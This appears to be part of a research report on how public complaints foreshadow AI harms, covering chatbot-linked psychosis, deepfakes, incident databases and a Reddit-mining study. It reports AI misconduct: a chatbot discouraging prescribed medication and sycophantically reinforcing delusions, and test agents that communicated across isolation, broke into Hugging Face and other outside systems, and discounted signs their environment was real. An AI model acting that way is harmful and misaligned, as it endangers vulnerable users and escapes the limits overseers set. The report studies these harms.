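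A later case shows that a chatbot can do harm during a manic episode even if it did not cause the episode. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, report on a man in his 30s who became manic after taking psilocybin, ketamine and cocaine. They think the drugs were the more likely cause, but ChatGPT discouraged him from taking the antipsychotic that doctors had prescribed, and he cited its advice when he refused the medication.

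Two studies searched large numbers of patient records for such cases. In Denmark, Østergaard and two colleagues searched notes from September 2022 to June 2025 on nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty misspellings. Petrova (2026), in *AI and mental health*, reports that they found 181 matching notes about 126 patients. Chatbot use seemed to have harmed 38 of these patients, most often by worsening delusions (11 patients). Another 32 seemed to have used chatbots constructively, for example to understand their symptoms.

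The Danish figures are probably too low, because staff did not routinely ask about chatbots. For the same reason, they cannot show a trend. Aarhus University's *New research* reports that notes of possible harm increased over time, but Østergaard attributes part of the increase to greater awareness among staff. The researchers say they have not documented a direct causal link.

Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of 215,712 mental health patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They classed 28 of them, or 0.013%, as having psychosis that chatbot use had worsened. For 17 of the 28, this was a first psychotic episode. Bergson and colleagues say their figure agrees with OpenAI's, but theirs is a share of patients over more than three years and OpenAI's is a share of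 users in a week or of messages, so the agreement means little.

They also found that 24 of the 28 cases dated from after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. That period makes up 57% of the time they studied, so an even spread would put about 16 cases in it. The excess is suggestive, but by then far more people were using chatbots and doctors had started to hear about the problem.

Reviews published in 2026 do not settle whether chatbots cause psychosis. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, think it equally plausible that already vulnerable people turn to intensive chatbot use, which then makes them worse. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review from August, concludes that the evidence cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. Another August review, *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*,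 included 119 articles. Only seven were about AI psychosis, and six of those were conceptual.

*Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) describes the largest analysis of delusional chat logs, which covers 19 users and 391,562 messages. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic. That fits Østergaard's hypothesis, although logs from people who became delusional cannot show what would have happened to them without a chatbot. *AI psychosis is not a new threat* (Carlbring and Andersson, 2025) notes that people with psychosis have long built films, radio and television into their delusions, but accepts that a chatbot adds a new risk because it answers back.

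So lay reports were right that chatbots sometimes encourage delusions. More than a year after the Reddit thread, researchers still don't know how often this makes someone ill who would otherwise have stayed well.

### Sexual deepfakes

In late 2017 a Reddit user called "deepfakes" posted pornographic videos in which software had put famous actresses' faces on other women's bodies. His posts are the earliest widely known public record of the harm, but the warning came from a journalist, Samantha Cole, who wrote about him for Vice's technology site Motherboard on December 11. Reddit banned the forum for these videos on February 7, 2018, 58 days after her article.

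The women in the videos could not easily raise the alarm, since they had no reason to know that the videos existed. Experts were not much help at first either. Computer scientists had published methods for altering faces in video by 2016, but much of the early debate was about faked speeches by politicians. In 2019 Deeptrace, a company that sold detection tools, counted 14,678 deepfake videos online and classed 96% as non-consensual pornography. The forum had been a better guide to how people would use the technology than the debate about faked speeches.

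Virginia extended its law on sharing intimate images to cover faked ones in July 2019. A federal law followed almost six years later. In October 2023, teenage girls in Texas and New Jersey learned that classmates had used AI to make nude images of them, and some of the girls and their mothers campaigned for a law. The Take It Down Act, signed on May 19, 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. It also requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

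The Act came seven years and five months after Cole's article, but some institutions accepted that the harm was real much sooner. Reddit did so in 58 days and Virginia in under 19 months. The remaining delay was mostly legislative. The harm had also changed. In 2017, making a convincing fake took some skill and many pictures of a celebrity, but by 2023 a schoolboy could make one with an app and one photograph of a classmate.

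### AI agents that broke into outside systems

Ordinary users could not have given the first warning in every case. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, published in August by the evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had communicated with one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

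Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models entered real outside systems during tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected the models to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered companies' systems during tests.

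These tests were not part of any product that people use, and the companies and their evaluators held most of the evidence of what the agents had done. An affected firm might notice an intruder, but it could not easily tell a test agent from a criminal. The public learned of the incidents from the people who ran or investigated the tests. An incident that a company kept quiet about might never appear in any list of recognised harms.

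People have feared for decades that machines would escape human control, but that fear is too vague to be proved wrong, so it should not count as a warning. "AI will go rogue" would fit almost any incident, and it names no system or fault that anyone could check. Developers and evaluators, by contrast, had identified hacking as a dangerous ability and were testing for it. On November 16, about four months after the Hugging Face attack, California sued OpenAI over it.

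### Lead times compared

The table counts time from the first public lay report. The Claude row refers to the complaints of spring 2026.

| Case | First expert hypothesis | First public lay report | Time to press coverage | Time to company acknowledgment | Time to scientific or other research | Time to official action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o sycophancy | 2023 | March 27 to April 22, 2025 | Under 4 weeks | 5 to 31 days | Negative (research dates from 2023) | About 8 months |
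| Delusions linked to chatbots | August 2023 | About May 1, 2025 | Days | About 3 months | Over 6 months | About 7 months |
| Sexual deepfakes | No clear date | December 11, 2017 | None (a journalist gave the warning) | 58 days (Reddit) | Under 2 years | Under 19 months (Virginia); 7 years 5 months (federal) |
| Claude quality complaints | None | On or after March 4, 2026 | Weeks | At most 50 days | None | None |
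| Agents breaking into outside systems | Before the 2026 tests | None | No lead time | No lead time | No lead time | No lead time |

In the first four cases, the public warning came a few days to three months before the company acknowledged the problem. In the first two, experts had already described the general danger, and users showed that it was happening in a product people were using.

The delay also depends on what the institution has to accept. OpenAI could confirm excessive flattery by reading its model's replies, and could undo most of the damage by restoring an old version. Accepting that a chatbot contributes to psychosis takes medical evidence, which is slow to collect, and exposes a company to lawsuits. The length of the delay may therefore reflect how hard a warning was to check and how much the institution stood to lose by accepting it.

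### Why these cases have no useful average

The average time to company acknowledgment in the first four cases is about 55 days, using the midpoint of the range for sycophancy and the upper limit for Claude. The table includes these cases only because the harm proved real and became well known, so the average does not represent the public's usual head start.

Leaving out harms that have not yet been officially recognized distorts the average delay in the other direction. For example, users might first report ten real harms in January 2025, and companies might admit five after one month and the other five after three years. An average calculated in 2026 would include only the first five and come to one month, but the true average would be 18.5 months. Averages for current AI harms are especially prone to this error because almost all of the harms are recent.

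The date of the first informal warning is also unreliable when researchers look for it afterwards. If one in a million users posts each month that a chatbot is damaging their mind, whether or not it is, a product with 500 million users will generate 500 such posts a month. A researcher who knows that the harm was later confirmed can always find an early post that seems to predict it, so the date of the earliest match depends more on the number of posts than on anyone's foresight.

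Choosing different cases would not solve this. A set of five popular fears that came to nothing would be no more representative.

### A fair test

A fair test would check both how often informal warnings proved correct and how often harms were preceded by such warnings. Nobody appears to have done both for AI.

The forward half would begin with a random sample of public warnings, perhaps 1,000 from a single month, drawn before anyone knows how they will turn out. Researchers would count a post and its copies as one warning so that a single popular rumour could not fill the sample. They would record what each warning claims about the problem's existence, size and cause. Specialists, such as psychiatrists for delusions and engineers for software faults, would then check the claims without knowing how widely each post had spread. The researchers would return to the warnings every year for several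 years and record any official recognition.

This would measure precision, the share of warnings that are real, but many warnings would probably remain unsettled. If 100 of the 1,000 proved real, 300 proved false and 600 stayed open after three years, precision could be anywhere from 10% to 70%. Precision among the 400 settled cases would be 25%, but that figure would apply to all the warnings only if the open cases resembled the settled ones. They probably would not, because software faults are easier to settle than harms to health.

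The backward half would begin with a list of recognised harms and measure recall, the share that the public had warned about beforehand. The list has to come from sources that do not depend on public complaints, such as companies' fault reports, evaluators' findings, court rulings and clinical studies. Incident databases compiled from the news would favour harms that users had already publicised. The list should also include harms that no user could have seen, like the break-ins of 2026, because leaving them out would overstate recall.

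For each harm, researchers would search for earlier posts that describe the same problem in the same system. They would need to set the standard in advance, for example five unrelated people within a month, so that a lone post cannot count as foresight. They could also mix in plausible harms that never happened. Suppose they find enough earlier posts for 30 of 60 real harms, and also for 12 of 60 invented ones. Chance alone produces a match 20% of the time, so the true recall *r* satisfies:

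0.2 + 0.8*r* = 0.5

That gives a recall of about 38%, well below the 50% that a simple count would suggest.

Both halves would work better with a separate recognition date for each part of a warning. For delusions linked to chatbots, OpenAI's August 2025 statement could date the recognition that the harm exists, but the date for recognition of its cause would still be blank. A study that allowed only one date per harm would have to count the case as either fully confirmed or not confirmed at all.

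## Searching social media for warnings of AI harm

A fair test of lay warnings would require reading an enormous number of posts, which language models have made cheap. In October 2026, Rowe and colleagues at Google published a method that sorts millions of Reddit posts by the AI harm they describe, at a computing cost of $3,515. They argue that the method cuts the time needed to detect a harm from months to days.

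### From 5.7 million posts to 47 kinds of harm

The researchers labelled 124 posts from 90 hand-picked forums and used them to write instructions for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's cheaper language models. The model applied the instructions to a sample of posts from May and June 2026 across Reddit's active forums. The researchers kept the 1,000 forums where harm posts were most common, labelled another 310 posts from them and revised the instructions, for instance to exclude complaints about account access that mentioned no AI tool.

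They then collected 5.7 million posts from those forums, dating from January 2025 to June 2026, leaving out comments and posts of fewer than 50 words. The model flagged 574,761 of the posts, about one in ten, as being about AI harm.

The model summarised each flagged post and reduced the summaries to 1.6 million short phrases, such as "API token leaks". It merged similar phrases in batches until 43,000 were left, then arranged the 20,000 most common into 12 types of harm with 47 subtypes. It then labelled each post with one or more of these categories. The researchers supplied no existing list of AI risks, so the categories reflect what users wrote, as grouped by a Google model.

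Almost half of the posts (45%) fall under user frustration, which includes slow answers and subscription limits. Rowe and colleagues regard many of these posts as routine complaints that matter less to policymakers. The next largest are made-up or inaccurate answers (16%) and psychological distress (14%). Two researchers checked 129 labels on 60 posts and judged 89% correct, but they had agreed only 72% of the time before discussing their disagreements. Small differences in size between subtypes therefore mean little.

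The method is better at counting common harms than at finding new ones. New harms are rare at first, so keeping only the 20,000 most common phrases may discard them. Choosing forums by their posts in May and June 2026 can also exaggerate growth. If harm posts rose from 5% to 20% of the total in one forum over the 18 months and fell from 20% to 5% in an equally large one, the overall share would be unchanged, but selecting forums by their final share would keep only the first and show a fourfold rise. Rowe and colleagues report that harm posts increased throughout the period, and some of that increase may come from how they chose the forums.

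### What users add to an expert list and what they leave out

The researchers compared their categories with the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of risks that academics compiled from existing research and sorted into 24 categories. The Reddit list fully covered 13 of these, partly covered eight and missed three.

The clearest addition users make to expert lists of AI harms is grief over the loss of an AI companion, the subject of 8,477 posts. Rowe and colleagues found no direct equivalent in any expert list they reviewed. Some people used the language of bereavement to write about a withdrawn chatbot model. Others objected to that description and said they simply missed the model's tone and wanted to be able to choose that model.

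Users also described four distinct kinds of privacy harm:

| Privacy harm | Posts | One user's account |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure of personal information | 36,045 | Used a chatbot as a therapist, deleted the account and now fears that the chats will leak |
| Surveillance and tracking | 21,638 | Quit a new job on learning that AI monitored calls and staff at the front desk |
| Training on data without consent | 8,091 | Found that privacy settings changed back after every major update |
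| Leaks of business data or code | 6,896 | Saw a colleague paste more than 200 customer records into a chatbot |

Rowe and colleagues say that the MIT list treats privacy as a single category, which is a little unfair because their own comparison also matches surveillance and training data to other MIT categories. A list with 47 entries will also look more detailed than one with 24. But the finer division is useful to a company, since stopping settings from resetting is a different job from stopping one user's data from appearing in another's session. Many posts in the largest group, like the one about the therapy chats, express a fear that something will leak, so the counts don't measure privacy breaches.

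The three missing categories are concentration of power, environmental harm, and the welfare and rights of AI systems. The eight partly covered categories include weapons, dangerous capabilities, and AI that pursues goals that conflict with human goals. The Reddit list is therefore weakest on harms to society as a whole and on risks that mainly developers and evaluators can observe.

Rowe and colleagues point out that more than 70% of the posts describe harm to the person writing. Their rule on hypothetical dangers made this imbalance worse, because the filter would probably reject a calm argument that a few AI companies will control the economy. Some participants in the Carnegie Mellon survey raised environmental harm themselves, so the lack of an environmental category does not show that people are unconcerned about it.

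### Precision and recall

To test the filter, two researchers read 50 posts that it had flagged and 50 that it had not. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are about AI harm, and recall is the share of posts about AI harm that the filter flags. A post counts as being about AI harm if it describes one, whether or not the harm happened, so neither figure measures how often users are right.

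Rowe and colleagues report a precision of 0.70 and a recall of 0.97. These figures imply that 35 of the 50 flagged posts were true hits and that the filter missed one harm post among the 50 unflagged ones:

precision = 35 / 50 = 0.70

recall = 35 / (35 + 1) = 0.97

The precision figure applies to the whole collection, because the 50 flagged posts were a random sample of all flagged posts. It implies that about 402,000 of the 574,761 posts are about AI harm and about 172,000 are not. Rowe and colleagues relied on the later sorting to remove the wrongly flagged posts, but only 21,629 posts went into the "other" category, so most of the wrongly flagged posts are probably still in the counts.

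The recall figure does not carry over in the same way. The sample contained equal numbers of flagged and unflagged posts, but in the collection the unflagged posts outnumber the flagged ones nine to one. Each unflagged post in the sample stands for about 104,000 others, so the single miss represents about 104,000 missed posts:

recall ≈ 402,000 / (402,000 + 104,000) ≈ 0.79

Even this estimate is very uncertain, because it depends on one post. Finding one miss in 50 is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.05% to about 10.6%:

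| Share of unflagged posts that are about AI harm | Posts missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 2,600 | 99% |
| 2% (the rate in the sample) | 104,000 | 79% |
| 10.6% | 549,000 | 42% |

The researchers could estimate recall more precisely by reading more unflagged posts. If they read 1,000 and found 20 that should have been flagged, recall would be between about 72% and 86%. At a minute a post, this would take each reader about 17 hours.

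A recall of 79% would be good enough for tracking large categories over time if the filter missed about the same share each month. It is more worrying for early warning, because a filter is probably most likely to miss harms described in unfamiliar words. The calculation also doesn't count anything the researchers excluded before filtering, including posts under 50 words. That minimum would exclude a screenshot with a one-line caption, like the post that began the Twitter cropping complaints.

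### Whether detection takes days instead of months

The evidence for faster detection comes mainly from sudden rises in posts about grief. The two largest came in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and at first withdrew GPT-4o, and in February 2026, when it retired GPT-4o for good. Smaller rises followed Character.AI's restrictions on users under 18 in October 2025 and its removal of older chat models in spring 2026. Rowe and colleagues say the effects were visible in their data within days.

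Posts increased within days, but the researchers only ran the analysis in August 2026, a year after the first rise, when they already knew about the product changes. OpenAI knew without the tool that users were upset, since it had briefly restored GPT-4o after the backlash.

The "months" in the claim refer to how long news-based databases and revisions of expert lists generally take. Rowe and colleagues did not measure lead times, because they did not compare the date of any rise in posts with the date a company, database or regulator recognised the same harm. Posts about AI agents that leaked data or took unwanted actions also grew steeply in early 2026, as companies released more capable agents, but experts already knew of those risks.

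An early-warning system also needs a rule for when to raise an alarm. Tracking 47 subtypes weekly for 78 weeks takes 3,666 checks. If chance alone triggered an alarm in 1% of them, about 37 alarms would be false. A team looking back, knowing that a company withdrew a popular model in August, can easily pick out the genuine rise, but a team watching live would have to investigate every alarm.

Rowe and colleagues leave open whether users' anxieties reliably predict harm. This matters because one of their largest subtypes, with 40,959 posts, is anxiety about AI itself, including fear of unemployment and human extinction. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* makes a stronger claim, describing online communities as "early-warning sensors", but it cites earlier research for this and did not test whether warnings came early in its own 2,428 posts.

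### What drug safety researchers found

Drug regulators have a similar problem, because some side effects appear only after a medicine goes on sale and many are never officially reported. In France, an estimated 78% to 99% of side effects went unreported between 1997 and 2002, according to *Monitoring Adverse Drug Events in Web Forums*. Patients do discuss side effects online, so researchers have been searching their posts for more than a decade.

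The hardest test came from the European project WEB-RADR. In *Assessment of the Utility of Social Media for Broad-Ranging Statistical Signal Detection*, Caster, Dietrich and colleagues (2018) searched Twitter and Facebook for warning signs about 75 drugs, using standard statistical methods to find drugs and symptoms that appeared together more often than expected. They compared the results with 62 changes that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had made to drug labels and with 200 other confirmed safety signals. Rowe and colleagues have no such comparison with official recognition. The approach performed poorly, and the researchers advised against using it at the expense of other safety work.

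The result may be too pessimistic. *The Value of Social Media Analysis for Adverse Events Detection and Pharmacovigilance*, a review of later research, notes that the project recognised side effects mainly by matching strings of text, a method that was extremely basic even then. Such a program could miss a patient who writes that her legs "feel like lead". Today's language models would probably do much better, though someone would have to repeat the test to find out. The project also found some value in posts on neglected subjects such as taking medicines during pregnancy.

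Better software for searching social media cannot find harms that people don't post about. Duh, Cremieux and colleagues (2016), in *Can social media data lead to earlier detection of drug‐related adverse events?*, compared patients' online reviews of the cholesterol drug atorvastatin with reports to the FDA. In the reviews, 2.5% of the pain reports were serious, compared with 38.2% of those sent to the FDA. Social media may also underrepresent serious harms from AI, because someone in hospital with delusions is less likely to post about a chatbot than someone annoyed by its tone.

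There is little evidence on how quickly social media reveals harm. *Utility of social media and crowd-intelligence data for pharmacovigilance* found 19 documents on how useful social media is for monitoring drug safety, and only one focused on when side effects were detected. A summary of that review from CIHR, Canada's health research funder, still concludes that social media can reveal side effects earlier than official alerts, but describes such monitoring systems as at an early stage.

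More recent work on cannabis has produced much better numbers. Desai, Tiyyala and colleagues (2025), in *Waldo*, trained a language model to recognise posts about bad reactions to cannabis products. Human readers had already found 335 possible cases among 10,000 posts from a forum about delta-8-THC, a cannabis compound. The tool, also called Waldo, found 323 of them and wrongly flagged 22 other posts:

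precision = 323 / (323 + 22) = 93.6%

recall = 323 / 335 = 96.4%

An older ChatGPT model found only 172 of the posts that described a bad reaction and wrongly flagged 401 others. Its accuracy was still 94.4% because so few posts described one. A program that flagged nothing would have been 96.65% accurate, so accuracy is a poor measure for any search for rare harms.

Waldo's scores are probably a little too high. According to Science News' *Can AI spot harmful health side effects on social media?*, the team trained Waldo on some of the 10,000 posts and tested it on the rest, but the published counts cover all 335 cases, so they may include posts it was trained on.

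The team then ran Waldo on 437,132 posts from 20 other cannabis forums, and it flagged 28,832. Readers checked 250 of the flagged posts, and 215 (86%) described a bad reaction. Nobody checked the unflagged posts, so recall is unknown. Recall would be about 86% if 1% of the unflagged posts described a bad reaction and about 55% if 5% did.

Reddit may hold far more reports of adverse events from delta-8-THC than the FDA's database does. *Self-reported adverse events associated with ∆8-Tetrahydrocannabinol (Delta-8-THC) Use*, which supplied Waldo's training posts, found 326 case listings for the compound in that database. If all 65,200 posts in the Reddit forum resembled the sample of 10,000, the forum would contain nearly 2,200 possible cases.

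But WEB-RADR tested whether posts pointed to side effects that regulators accept as real, while Waldo only recognises posts in which someone describes a bad reaction. For example, one user asked whether a cannabis extract had caused the ringing in their ears, and Waldo is right to flag that post whether or not the extract was to blame. Rowe and colleagues' filter does the same job for a much wider range of harms, so good scores for either tool do not show whether the posts point to real harms. Richard Lomotey, an information technology expert who was not part of the Waldo team, also warned Science News that a tool trained on one task may do worse on a very similar one.

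Searching for a more specific claim can make posts easier to check. *Transformer-Based Topic Modeling* narrowed about 1.8 million Reddit posts and comments on cannabis to 1,177 in which people said they had needed medical attention. Researchers could search in the same way for posts saying that a chatbot put someone in hospital, then compare the trend with patient records like those that doctors searched in Denmark and Tennessee.

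### How incident databases handle lay reports

Most complaints about AI enter an incident database only if a journalist writes about them. Booth (2026) explains in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* that the AI Incident Database combines news stories about the same event into one entry. Daniel Atherton, an editor of the database, told Booth that journalists cover only some incidents and that people submit only some of that coverage. Reported incidents grew by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, but Atherton attributes part of the rise to greater media attention.

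Lay reports sometimes attract wider attention, as the Reddit thread about delusions did after Rolling Stone covered it. Reports of widespread but dull harms are much less likely to do so.

Editors who know of a harm may still struggle to record it. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues describe several difficulties, such as deciding whether a chatbot making the same mistake with thousands of people is one incident or thousands. They have proposed linking such repeats to a known incident as "variants". The 8,477 posts about grief might then become a handful of entries, one for each withdrawn model.

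Slow harms are also hard to date. In the Netherlands, a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false accusations of benefit fraud against many families, some of whom lost their children to foster care. Paeth and colleagues cannot say exactly when the algorithm came into use or when the harm ended, so nobody could calculate a precise lead time from the entry. In other cases, the editors cannot establish that the AI system caused the harm.

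Reliance on news also affects which harms look common. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues) compared the database with the MIT repository and with the risks that developers describe for models they publish on the platform Hugging Face. Developers focused on technical faults and bias, while researchers focused on governance and effects on society. Both groups underrated malicious use and misinformation, which made up the largest share of incidents in the database.

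The Reddit posts that Rowe and colleagues flagged show a different pattern. Of these, 2.8% concerned fraud and scams, 2.6% deepfakes and 0.4% political disinformation. News coverage favours crimes and scandals, while Reddit users write mostly about products they use. Rao and colleagues' conclusion that experts underrate fraud is plausible, but fraud's share of incidents in a database built from news is weak evidence of how common it is.

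A reporting system could avoid this dependence on journalists by taking reports directly from the people affected. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied nine safety-critical industries, including aviation, medicines and pesticides. They argue for collecting reports from many kinds of people, because each may know something the others do not. In one study of an emergency department, staff identified the most new incidents, but patients and their families also helped identify some. In the United States, sources of pesticide poisoning reports include farm workers, doctors, laboratories and poison control centres.

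Existing AI laws mostly require reports from companies. As of July 2025, only China and the European Union had adopted reporting requirements for general-purpose AI. The EU's AI Act and a later California law cover only the most serious incidents, so they would miss almost everything in the Reddit collection. China's rules also require AI companies to give users a way to report problems.

A public reporting channel is of little use if people can't find it. The FDA has had a consumer reporting form since 2007, but Desai and colleagues say that most people have never heard of it. Someone who wants to report a reaction to the cannabis extract CBD might reasonably choose "other products not listed" from the first menu, but that option doesn't lead to the form.

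Whoever runs the system must also decide what the reports are for. Wei and Heim found that few systems both help an industry learn from mistakes and punish those responsible, because companies will not volunteer their mistakes to an agency that may fine them. User complaints avoid part of this problem because users don't risk fines. But if users complain only to the company, outsiders can't count the complaints unless the law requires the company to pass them on.
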